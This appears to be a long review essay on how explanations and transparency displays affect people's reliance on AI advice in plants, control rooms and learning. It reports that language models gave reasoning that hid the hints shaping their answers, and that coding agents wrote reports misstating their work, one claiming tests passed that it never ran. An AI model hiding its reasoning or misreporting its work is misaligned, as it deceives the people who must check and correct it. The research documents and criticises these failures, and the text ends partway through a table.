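Nguyen and colleagues suspect that fluent text made people less inclined to look at the underlying readings. The statistical tests compare all three groups at once, so they do not establish that the chat was worse than the dashboard. Nguyen and colleagues call the participants operators but required only some experience with AI or machine learning, so people who guard drone networks for a living might have checked the readings more.

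### What the pooled results hide

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, in standard deviations), but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.23). Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference to either result.

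The relative skill of person and AI mattered far more. People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In one of the experiments, people alone classified 81% of bird images correctly, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When the task was to detect fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

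Their finding on explanations is weaker than it sounds, because it comes from comparing experiments that used explanations with others that did not, and these also differed in many other ways, including the task and the participants. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) looked more directly at what explanations add to AI advice. It analyzed 27 articles about classification tasks, and its comparison of advice with and without explanations included 7,706 participants. On average, explanations added a small gain in performance. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

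A similar pattern appeared in an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of medical studies, reports that they read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction. The gain from adding this explanation was not statistically significant.

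Average accuracy can rise slightly because people agree with the AI more often, even if they have not become better at checking its advice. This seems to have happened with the radiologists who saw heatmaps. If an AI is right in 80 of 100 two-way choices, accepting an extra 5% of both its right and its wrong recommendations adds three correct decisions. If the AI is right in only 40, the same change results in one fewer correct decision. An average over many experiments also combines cases like the Siemens factory, where heatmaps helped workers a lot, with cases like the job applicants, where the charts did harm.

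### Reasons written for the reader

An explanation can persuade people because it fits what they already believe, even if it does not describe what the system did. Developers may favour such explanations without meaning to deceive anyone. Bansal and colleagues, for example, chose their method for highlighting words in reviews partly because human judges had ranked its results highest. Judges can tell whether a highlighted word seems relevant, but not whether the model relied on it.

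Faithfulness requires a different kind of test, and Nguyen and colleagues ran one on their feature-importance scores. They took the inputs that an explanation ranked highest, replaced them with values from other cases and recorded how far the model's confidence in its original answer fell:

*drop for the top k inputs = original probability − average probability after replacing them*

They averaged the drop over the top one to five inputs. A large drop suggests that the explanation identified inputs that mattered. However, the test covers only the scores, and the language model in the chat could have left out or distorted something when it turned those scores into prose.

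An explanation can also match a system's outputs while hiding what drives them. Lakkaraju and Bastani showed in 2020 that people can construct explanations of opaque models that mislead experts. This is possible because inputs often vary together. If an extruder's software reacts to the supplier and one supplier's plastic always arrives damp, a rule about moisture may reproduce nearly every recommendation. Operators will probably find moisture a more sensible reason than the supplier. But when that supplier starts delivering dry material, the software will still make the same adjustment, and anyone who believed the rule will not expect the error.

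People without special skill can use a language model to produce a convincing case for a wrong answer. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) had a language model write explanations for right and wrong answers to exam questions in fields such as medicine, law and mathematics. They specified what kind of reasoning, evidence and tone to use. Each of 205 people saw 40 answers, 30 of them wrong, and rated their trust in each from 1 to 7.

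In about 65% of ratings, participants said they had relied mainly on the explanation. Their average trust in those cases was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. When they relied on their own knowledge, their average trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Expert-sounding explanations, with citations or statistics and a neutral tone, were among the most persuasive. Flattery and emotional language were generally less persuasive.

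The near-identical ratings probably exaggerate the problem. Participants who spotted a mistake would tend to say they had relied on their own knowledge, so the remaining ratings of wrong answers would mostly come from people who had missed the mistake. The experiment also had no group without explanations, so it cannot show how much trust the explanations created. But the results suggest that most people judged most answers by how well the AI argued for them, and that this barely helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

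In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 participants to predict people's incomes or whether students would pass a course, with help from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Some saw only the model's prediction, while others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Written explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, without meaningfully changing their accuracy. In exploratory analyses, the more persuasive versions appeared to slow people down and make them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Marusich and colleagues also note that a language model can make an explanation more persuasive without being any more confident in its answer.

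In these experiments, the researchers chose the style of the explanation, but a language model's ordinary account of its own reasoning can also be unfaithful. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then often chose A for a new question and gave explanations that didn't mention the pattern. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found the same problem in newer models that reason at length before answering. They slipped hints into questions and looked at cases where the hints had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

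An operator should therefore treat a language model's stated reasons as claims to check, not as a record of how it reached its answer.

### Reports on work that nobody watched

Checking is harder when a system carries out a long series of actions and then reports on them itself. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) measured how much such reports cover in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*. They analysed 5,851 sessions in which software developers delegated work to coding agents, AI systems that read and edit files and run commands on their own. A log recorded every action independently of the agent's final report.

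On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions in the log. This is partly unavoidable, because a useful summary has to leave things out, and a typical session had 59 actions while a typical report made four claims. But readers cannot tell from the report what is missing. Reports were only slightly less complete in sessions where the developer later had to change the agent's work, so an incomplete report gave readers little warning of problems.

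When an agent had departed from its original plan, its report also tended to be closer to the plan than to what the agent had done. In some reports, the agent claimed results without taking the action needed to establish them. In one, it stated that all tests had passed, although the log showed that it had only searched the test files and never run them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do not estimate how common such claims are, because they found the language model they used to check them too lenient when they compared its verdicts with their own.

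These findings apply to coding agents and may not carry over to industrial software, but a plant that lets a system regulate an extruder overnight could face the same difficulty. In the morning, the operator might read "Pressure stable after adjusting zone three", which is plausible. The operator would need the pressure readings and the list of changes to check whether it is true and whether the system changed anything else.

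### Right advice that looks wrong

Surprise helps people catch errors only if their expectations are good, because an operator who misunderstands the machine will be surprised by correct advice. Hunsicker and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of surprise could improve decisions, but their experiment covered only surprise at errors. Their results still suggest that people can wrongly reject correct advice, since participants moved an average of 15 points away from scores that were already right, which made their ratings less accurate. The same problem appeared in the drone experiment, where participants without explanations adopted the system's correct verdict in only 35% of the cases where they had first decided otherwise.

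People can also reject advice that contradicts no fact they know because they would have solved the problem differently. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2016) studied this among air traffic controllers in *Strategic Conformance*. Controllers first resolved conflicts between aircraft in a simulator. Later they saw the same situations, disguised, with advice that supposedly came from an automated system. Some of the advice replayed the controller's own earlier solution, and some was a colleague's solution that worked but took a different approach. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often, agreed with them more strongly and responded to them faster.

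Both kinds of advice would have kept the aircraft apart, so safety alone cannot explain the preference. The preference may still have been partly reasonable, because a controller who follows an unfamiliar plan has to monitor it and may be slower to notice when it starts to go wrong. On the extruder, one operator might correct high pressure by slowing the screw, while the software recommends more heat. Either could work, but the operator knows from experience what a slower screw will do next.

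Designers could probably increase acceptance, particularly when a system is new, by making the software imitate each operator's habits. But software that always recommends what the operator would have done anyway can add little, and it may repeat the operator's mistakes in a way that looks like independent confirmation.

A less drastic option is to keep the advice and adapt the explanation. *From Text to Trust* (2025) cites research in which people saw only the parts of an explanation that matched their own reasons for a decision. They agreed with the AI more overall but relied on it less when it was wrong, possibly because explanations of wrong answers contain few such matches. This method can't help much when advice is right for a reason the operator has never considered. Records of similar past runs would help more in that case.

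Level 2 assistance, where the system suggests several settings, also reduces the problem. Operators can choose the option that suits their way of working and see how much predicted quality they give up. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) instead suggests showing reasons in favour of a recommendation when the person's trust is low. People who already trust the system would then see less material that encourages them to agree.

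### Making people think first

The main reply to this evidence is that explanations fail because people barely engage with them. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) gives this view some support. It used an eye tracker to record where people looked while they considered an AI's recommendations for a hospital's shift plan. Explanations drew their attention away from the plan, which they needed in order to judge the recommendations. People liked the explanations, but accepted the advice about as often as they did without them.

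If lack of engagement is the problem, better wording will not solve it, but designers can change the procedure so that people have to think before they accept advice. This is called cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 participants chose which ingredients to replace to lower a meal's carbohydrate content, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. One group decided first and then saw the AI's suggestion, another had to wait for the suggestion, and a third saw it only on request.

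These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing a suggestion and explanation straight away, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. People who enjoy demanding thinking also benefited more, so the designs may be least helpful to those most inclined to accept advice without reflection.

Hunsicker and colleagues' findings suggest that deciding first should help, because it gives people an expectation that a wrong recommendation can violate. But in the drone experiment, where all participants decided first, those who used the chat still abandoned most of their correct first decisions when the system was wrong. A first decision is useful only if the person has good grounds for it and is willing to defend it. A proud or stubborn operator may instead cling to a first choice after seeing better advice.

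An organisation can avoid both problems by keeping the AI from influencing the first judgement. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) tested a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case independently, and a second person's judgement settles any disagreement. This was more accurate than giving people AI advice with an explanation in 11 of 16 experimental conditions. It did worse at detecting fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51% of the time, so the tie-breaker's judgement was close to chance. A plant using this procedure would also need a second competent person on the shift.

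Requiring operators to make a first choice also takes time. Marusich and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which some interventions reduced over-reliance on language models but slowed decisions. Suppose an extruder operator gets 30 recommendations a shift and needs two minutes to choose settings before seeing each one. That takes an hour, most of it wasted if the software is right in 95% of jobs with standard material. It makes more sense to require a first choice only for the new supplier's material, where 45% of recommendations are wrong. A newcomer may not know what to choose for that material, but could still write down how they expect the pressure to change before reading the software's reasons.

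## Transparency in control rooms and plants

Much of the automation in a control room works without a decision from the crew. Automatic controllers open valves and start pumps, and the crew has to notice when something goes wrong. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, therefore design displays that continuously show what the automation is doing and why, which they call transparency.

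Engineers use "transparency" in two opposite senses. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, distinguish "seeing through" a machine from "seeing into" it. Someone who steers a robot from a distance wants to see through the equipment, as if handling the object directly, while a person who supervises automation and may have to take over needs to see into it.

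Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, describe how flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX pushed the nose down whenever a sensor indicated too steep a climb. Boeing expected the software to work unnoticed and left it out of the crew manual. In two fatal accidents, a faulty sensor triggered the software, and the pilots struggled against a system they could not understand.

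Skraaning and colleagues don't conclude that all automation should be visible. Electronic stability control in cars corrects skids silently and saves thousands of lives a year. Drivers have little use for a report on each correction. Operators who saw every detail of a plant's automation would almost certainly have too much to read.

### Aims, reasoning and projected outcomes

The best-known guide to what a display should show comes from Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory, who published it in 2014. They based it on situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, summarise its three levels, to which the following list adds invented examples from the extruder:

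1. The automation's aims and intentions: "Target pressure 180 bar. Raising the temperature in zone three."
2. Its reasoning: "Zone three has cooled by six degrees, and the stiffer plastic is pushing the pressure up."
3. The projected outcome: "Pressure should return to 180 bar in about eight minutes."

The levels are cumulative, so a level 3 display shows the aims and reasoning as well as the projected outcome. An operator who cannot judge the reasoning can still check the projection against what happens. If the display predicts that the pressure will stop rising within eight minutes and it is still climbing after that, something is wrong with the forecast, the machine or both.

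An operator who has to request an explanation will probably do so when something already looks odd. A transparent display shows information all the time, even when the automation is acting without recommending anything, so it can also alert an operator who suspected nothing. But it takes up screen space and competes with the plant's readings for attention.

Skraaning and colleagues found that researchers applying Chen's model put the same kind of information at different levels, sometimes within a single display. Performance improved from level to level in some experiments but not in others. They consider the evidence too inconsistent to validate the model, though it remains a convenient list of what an operator might want to know.

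### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments on transparency in safety-critical work, about half of them military. The results were mostly favourable, and only two experiments found that transparency increased mental workload. But 12 of the 17 used students or other people without expertise in the task. Four used experts, and in two of those the experts were car drivers.

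*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports the three experiments closest to plant operators' work. Licensed crews ran a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator, which reproduces the whole plant rather than a single task.

The first two experiments studied automation of individual components, such as controllers, interlocks (which block unsafe actions) and protection systems. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, the transparent version showed automatic activity next to the relevant component, had extra displays for the controllers and programs, and announced what the automation was doing. Crews with this version responded faster to disturbances, detected more deviations in the process and achieved more of their goals. They also found the work less complex.

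The announcements seem to have worked better when they included the cause of a failure. In the first experiment, they named the failed equipment but not the cause, and operators' ratings of their own situation awareness did not improve. In the second, the announcements also gave the cause, and the ratings improved. These ratings may partly reflect confidence, because operators judged their own awareness on a questionnaire.

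In the third experiment, the automation carried out whole procedures, starting the plant from cold while the crew watched and stepped in when the automation stopped. Without transparency, operators had to work out its progress from the plant's readings. With transparency, they also had separate displays that showed the current step, alerts, and past and upcoming actions. The displays made no difference to how well operators achieved their goals, their workload or their awareness of the process, but operators who had them detected fewer deviations and checked less of the plant's information.

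Operators may have watched the automation instead of the plant. A list of completed steps shows that the software sent its commands, but an operator still has to check the readings to see whether the plant responded as it should. The experiments cannot confirm this explanation because several things changed at once. The automation did more of the work, the crew did less, and the added information was on separate displays.

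Skraaning and Jamieson recommend applying the principle cautiously to automation that acts like an independent agent. On the extruder, their favourable results apply best to functions like the automatic heater control in zone three. A system that regulates the whole line, as at level 4 of REHAU's plans, is closer to what the third experiment tested.

### Navigators and student sailors

Ship navigators would face a similar change if software started to steer around other vessels. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (2024), Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret what an autonomous collision-avoidance system was doing in 16 traffic situations. Four versions of the display showed different amounts of information about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs. The researchers had first observed and interviewed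 11 navigators and developed the displays in workshops with five, according to the thesis that contains the experiment, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*.

More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without adding to their mental workload. Heavy traffic normally made the situation harder to understand, but with enough transparency, their understanding of the system's reasoning was about as good as in light traffic. But they needed more time to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display showed its reasoning, so the researchers advise caution about showing it when operators must act within seconds.

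The navigators' task was to understand the system, and nobody tested whether they would have overruled a bad manoeuvre. Some of the improvement is unsurprising, since a display of the system's reasoning contains the answers to questions about that reasoning.

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, measured whether people followed a similar system's advice. In their first experiment, 72 psychology students steered a simulated ship with an aid that recommended turning left or right and was correct 87% of the time. In an earlier study, students had followed such an aid only 71% of the time, often because its advice conflicted with the rule to pass behind the other ship. The new aid took the collision rules into account, and the instructions told students so. These students followed the aid's advice more often than those in the earlier study and steered more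 safely.

Pharmer and colleagues attribute this to transparency. But the aid had changed along with the instructions, so students may have liked its new advice better. In a second experiment, the researchers showed some students the aid's confidence in each recommendation, but this brought no benefit.

### Choosing vehicles with an imperfect adviser

The most systematic tests come from a group at the University of Western Australia, whose experiments share a task and differ in one or two features at a time. Participants choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send to search an area. They must compare the vehicles' travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery, which are weighted differently in each mission, and allow for route conditions such as rain. A program called the Recommender proposes one vehicle, and the participant accepts it or picks the other.

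In Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft's 2024 experiment, 131 students each completed 100 missions with low transparency and 100 with high transparency. They had up to 25 seconds for each mission and received feedback afterwards. The Recommender was right in 75% of missions. The low-transparency display showed how much weight the Recommender gave to each criterion. The high-transparency display also showed which vehicle it rated best on each criterion and how it had calculated the scores, including every condition it had taken into account.

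Whenever the Recommender was wrong, it had overlooked a condition or miscalculated its effect. With high transparency, participants could catch these errors by comparing the calculation with the map. They could see, for example, that the symbol for rain was missing or had the wrong number beside it.

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (hit rate) | 86% | 91% |
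| Wrong advice rejected (correct-rejection rate) | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |

These rates imply that correct decisions rose from about 82.5% to 86.5%. Accepting all the advice would have given 75%. The same students had been right about 83% of the time in practice missions without advice, so the Recommender made them faster but hardly more accurate until they could see how it had reached its advice. The comparison with the practice missions is rough, because they came first and there were only 20.

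High transparency also lowered workload and raised trust, but it did not reduce over-reliance. In 100 missions, participants rejected about ten good recommendations with low transparency and seven with high transparency. They accepted about seven bad ones with either display.

Half of the students also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and knew that this meant it was right 90% or 60% of the time. This had no overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust, although the students did use the information. They accepted 91% of right advice when confidence was high and 87% when it was lower, but rejected only 64% of wrong advice when confidence was high, compared with 74% when it was lower. These two effects offset each other, and more transparency did not change this.

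Confidence information can be more useful when low confidence strongly suggests that the advice is wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues contrast their result with a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots used an aid to deal with ice on an aircraft. When the aid reported low confidence, it was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by rejecting its advice. Operators have no such simple rule for advice that is right 60% of the time.

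### Why people gain more from right advice

The pattern in the table recurs in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), which pooled six of the Western Australian group's experiments. High transparency made people more likely to accept correct advice and better at telling correct advice from wrong advice, but it did not make them significantly more likely to reject wrong advice. It also made them quicker, lowered their workload, raised their trust and made them more inclined to agree with the advice.

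In the 2024 experiment, people became better at telling right advice from wrong because they accepted more of the right advice without accepting more of the wrong advice. They did not catch more errors.

That was a sensible use of it. Agreement rose from about 72% of missions to 75%, which is how often the advice was right. The usual signal-detection formula implies that people who could tell good advice from bad this well would have made the most correct decisions by agreeing slightly more often still. But in a plant where following bad advice can damage equipment, rejecting less good advice would do little to make up for the bad advice that operators still followed.

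With low transparency, participants accepted 28% of the wrong advice and rejected only 14% of the right advice, so they had more room to improve on wrong advice. They may not have improved because it is easier to confirm a sound calculation than to notice that one is missing a condition, or because people check less when they expect advice to be right. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft describe an earlier experiment by the group in which participants knew in advance how reliable the automation would be. Transparency helped them reject wrong advice when reliability was low, but not when it was high.

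*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that people can find the errors when they have to check for them. In the study, 142 students did a version of the vehicle task with a 60-second limit. After each choice, those who saw the system's calculations also had to say whether the calculations were accurate. They were right 93% of the time when the system also recommended a vehicle and 94% when it only showed its calculations. The calculations contained an error in about a third of missions, so a student who always answered "accurate" would have been right only about two thirds of the time.

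The difference between 93% and 94% was statistically significant but too small to matter much in practice. Both figures were high, perhaps because being asked to judge the calculations made students examine them, but the experiment had no group that saw the calculations without the question. An extruder display could similarly ask the operator to confirm the temperature in zone three rather than the whole recommendation.

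Gegoff and colleagues found that, overall, students chose the right vehicle in 89% of missions with recommendations and 85% without. They had thought that leaving out recommendations might help people use the calculations better, but the calculations significantly improved choices only when a recommendation came with them. However, a direct test found no significant difference in how much the calculations helped with and without recommendations.

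Not every experiment follows the pattern. Van de Merwe and colleagues' review includes a base-defence simulation in which transparency led people to accept more right proposals and reject more wrong ones. But Bhaskara and colleagues found in 2021 that transparency made people reject wrong advice less often and made them worse at telling right advice from wrong. An operator cannot rely on a transparent display to reveal the software's mistakes unless someone has tested it for that purpose.

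### Reminders, choice and attention

*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested calibration feedback in the vehicle task. When a participant's trust was inappropriate, a message told them to take their time and check the display carefully. The message did not improve their use of advice or make transparency more useful. Transparency itself again improved accuracy, speed, workload and trust.

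A general reminder to look harder doesn't show people where to look. In the plant simulation described earlier, people who had experienced an aid's failures in training checked its diagnoses more. An operator may learn more from one concrete failure, such as a reading the software missed, than from repeated advice to be careful.

Another idea is to let people call up the details when they want them. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues expected participants to examine information more closely if they had chosen to see it. In two experiments with 73 and 88 students, the Recommender was right 80% of the time and participants could choose high transparency for each mission. They chose it in 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second. Some students never chose it, including almost a quarter of those in the second experiment.

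Letting people choose the level of transparency did not improve accuracy compared with a fixed display. In the first experiment, students chose high transparency more often for missions they had rated as difficult, but not when a mistake would cost them more money. Difficulty is a reasonable guide to when people need help, but software can also fail on cases that look easy, so an extruder operator who opens explanations only for difficult jobs could miss an error in a routine one.

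These experiments are a weak test of choice, because even permanent high transparency did not significantly improve discrimination over all missions in either experiment. In the second experiment, it helped in the final block of missions but not in the first block. Students may have needed practice to use the display well, which would be a reason to judge a new plant display after weeks of use rather than on its first day.

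Transparency may also help some people more than others. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) measured attention control, the ability to focus on what matters and ignore distractions. In the vehicle task, transparency improved the use of advice only among people with higher attention control.

A simpler display might help people who cannot make use of a complex one, so a plant need not select operators by a psychological test. Operators' surroundings matter too. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues note that, in earlier experiments, transparency did not make up for the harm from time pressure or a second task. The students had one job on one screen, while an operator may have to watch several lines and deal with phone calls.

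### Two meta-analyses that disagree

Two meta-analyses published in 2023 pooled the results of many experiments to estimate the average effects of transparency, and they came to different conclusions. Sargent, Walters and Wickens found that transparency had a large benefit for the accuracy of people working with automation and a medium benefit for their speed. Pharmer and colleagues reported that it also improved situation awareness and made people depend more on the automation. Wickens co-wrote both papers.

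For a doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. According to a notice for a talk at TorCHI, a Toronto group for user interface designers and researchers, different versions of transparency had produced contradictory results even in similar settings.

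The two findings do not necessarily conflict. Failing to establish an average gain does not show that the gain is zero, particularly with ten studies whose results vary widely. Sargent and colleagues also defined transparency broadly, including raw data, confidence ratings and instructions about how an algorithm works, so their average is weak evidence about the effect of any one of these.

Rajabiyazdi's result is the better guide for anyone building a new display, because it is about what the next comparable study is likely to find. The Western Australian experiments show a fairly dependable gain, but only for one task and closely related displays, so a plant that adopts the general principle cannot count on the same gain.

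### What plant operators can see of a learning system

An engineer can draw a heater controller's rules on a display, but a machine-learning system may have no such rules, so designers must first decide how much of it operators can realistically understand. Skraaning and colleagues distinguish three possibilities for future nuclear plants. With full comprehension, operators understand the automation's inner workings. With attainable comprehension, they get a simplified rationale for what an opaque system does. With minimal comprehension, they don't see the automation running.

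Most explanations of machine learning offer attainable comprehension, while a rule-based model like the one for REHAU can bring operators closer to full comprehension. Skraaning and colleagues note that the most capable systems have so far tended to be the hardest to understand, so requiring full comprehension may mean giving up some performance.

Rajabiyazdi tested whether it helps to show people a simplified rationale for the output of machine-learning software. The software supported condition-based maintenance, in which a plant services equipment when its condition calls for it instead of at fixed intervals. In an experiment with 24 participants, Rajabiyazdi found no evidence that the rationale improved reliance or results. An experiment this small could easily have missed a moderate benefit, but the result does not support the common assumption that any rationale helps.

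What a plant displays to operators should also depend on the kind of automation. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory are developing two kinds of tool for nuclear control rooms. One diagnoses faults and recommends remedies but leaves every action to the operators. The vehicle experiments are the most relevant evidence for this tool. They suggest that operators who can see the calculation will reject good advice less often but will still accept some bad advice.

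The other tool puts written procedures on a computer, which can keep track of the current step and do calculations. If such software starts to carry out the steps itself, Skraaning and Jamieson's third experiment becomes more relevant. A display could then show each action beside the reading it should change, such as a valve command next to the flow through that valve. Operators would see in one place whether the software had acted and whether the plant had responded. Another experiment with licensed crews would be needed to test whether this restores the checking that declined in the simulator.

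## Learning the process from explanations

Operators may make better decisions while the screen shows how the software reached its advice. Heider and colleagues also claim that newcomers learn from this information and so need a supervisor less often later.

### Learning and following good advice

Learning means doing better later without the aid. Suppose a newcomer finds good settings in 40 of 100 jobs alone and in 80 with the software. A month later the software breaks down. If the newcomer now gets 40 right, they have followed good advice and learned nothing. If they get 60 right, they have learned something, but not necessarily because of the software. Someone who spent the same month practising without it might have reached 65. The fair measure is therefore a difference between two improvements:

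*learning from the aid = improvement in unaided score with the aid − improvement in unaided score without it*

In this example the result is 20 − 25 = −5, so the software slowed the newcomer's learning even though it doubled their success while it was running.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar result in schools, from a 2025 randomised trial with about a thousand high-school students. Students who could use a tutor based on GPT-4 did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI. Those results alone would have made the tutor look successful, but the same students did 17% worse in a later exam without it.

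To find out what the explanations contribute, researchers also need a group that gets the same recommendations without reasons. Few experiments include one.

### Five premises

The argument that explanations teach operators the process has five premises:

1. The explanation contains something the operator does not know.
2. It is true of the process and not only of the model.
3. The operator thinks it through.
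4. They retain it.
5. They can use it in new cases.

An explanation that helps an operator check advice may not teach them anything about the process. "Zone three has cooled to 184 degrees" lets an operator verify a recommendation, but someone who already knows how temperature affects pressure learns only the current reading. A newcomer also needs the general point that colder plastic is stiffer and raises the pressure, and has to notice it and think about it to learn from it.

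### Explanations with and without a recommendation

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested whether people learn from explanations they don't need to read. Online participants chose which of two meals had more of a certain nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. Each fact came up in three questions about different meals. The first tested what participants already knew, the second came with some form of help, and the third tested what they had learned.

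The researchers measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that a participant achieved:

*learning = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)*

Someone who rises from 50% to 65% scores 0.3. (If the score fell, they divided the change by the score before.)

The three experiments each used a different kind of AI help. In all of them, participants also answered some questions without AI. After each of these questions they learned whether their answer was right, and after some they also got the explanation.

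| AI help | Participants | Learning with AI help | Learning from right/wrong feedback | Learning from feedback plus explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own decision first, then recommendation and explanation | 268 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation without recommendation | 221 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three kinds of AI help improved the answers people gave at the time. But when the help included a recommendation, people learned no more than from hearing "correct" or "not quite". They learned much more when they had to work out the answer from the explanation, and Gajos and Mamykina found this again when they repeated the experiment with new participants.

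The explanations were worded the same throughout, and people learned from them when they came as feedback, so they must have contained something new. The difference was whether people needed them. A participant who is told that the left-hand meal contains more fat can click on it without reading about avocados, but one who is told only that avocados are fatty has to find the avocado. Gajos and Mamykina took the idea from research on navigation aids, in which people who saw their position on a map learned more about the route than people who also saw arrows telling them where to turn.

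It is more surprising that people learned nothing extra when they decided before seeing the AI's recommendation, since deciding first reduces over-reliance in some experiments. They may have just accepted or rejected the recommendation without connecting its reasons to their own. Deciding first can make people more willing to defend what they already know without teaching them anything new.

The researchers inferred how hard people thought from how much they learned, so deeper thinking is a likely but undemonstrated cause of the learning. The explanation also stood out more on the screen when there was no recommendation beside it. The simulated AI was always right, but a newcomer who reasons carefully from a false explanation may choose bad settings and remember the reasons for them.

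On the extruder, the software could show a trainee that the melt in zone three has cooled and that colder plastic flows less easily, then let the trainee choose the remedy. That would suit jobs where a mistake does little harm. With Level 1 assistance, operators choose the settings themselves, and the pressure gauge soon shows whether they were right. The software could also show its explanation again at that point, when the operator has a result to explain.

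### Explaining the likely mistake

People can learn from the explanation for a recommendation if it addresses the mistake they would otherwise have made. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. Many people would choose resistance training for her, but the AI recommends Pilates.

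An ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of Pilates, including that it suits Natalie's fitness and takes place indoors. A contrastive explanation named the popular choice, resistance training, and then covered only how the two differ: resistance training may build more muscle, but Pilates does much more for flexibility. The researchers predicted the popular choice with a second model, which they trained on the answers of people who had worked without help.

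The 628 participants did five tasks alone, then 14 with one of the aids or no aid, and then five more alone. The AI was right in ten of the 14. The table shows participants' scores in the last five tasks, adjusted for their scores in the first five.

| Help during the 14 tasks | Later score without help |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% |
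| Contrast with the person's own choice, after they had made it | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 47% |

People who saw the contrast with the predicted choice learned significantly more than those who saw ordinary explanations. Ordinary explanations were not significantly better than no help after correction for multiple comparisons, although a small benefit remains possible. The difference between the predicted and the random alternative was not quite significant, so predicting the mistake may matter less than it seems. Some participants may have learned only to distrust their first idea, because the popular choice named on the screen was always wrong.

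Better knowledge of exercise did not make people better at catching the AI's errors during the experiment. They accepted 58% of its wrong suggestions whichever kind of explanation they saw. How competent they felt was also unrelated to how much they had improved, so a plant that asks newcomers whether the explanations are teaching them anything will get unreliable answers.

For the extruder, a contrastive explanation might read: "New operators often slow the screw here. Heat zone three instead, because the plastic is too stiff and a slower screw would only cut output." The software would need data on new operators' typical mistakes. At level 1, a plant could find these in its records.

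### Programmers who asked for explanations

People who use a chat assistant can choose whether to ask for the answer or an explanation. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial with 52 programmers who had to learn Trio, an unfamiliar software library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution if asked. The others had only the instructions and a web search. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on how the library works, what a piece of code does and why it fails.

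The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the averages as about 50% with AI and 65% without. The gap was widest for questions about finding errors, the skill people most need when they supervise an AI. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time either (about 23 minutes compared with 25), partly because some participants spent many minutes writing questions to it.

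Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
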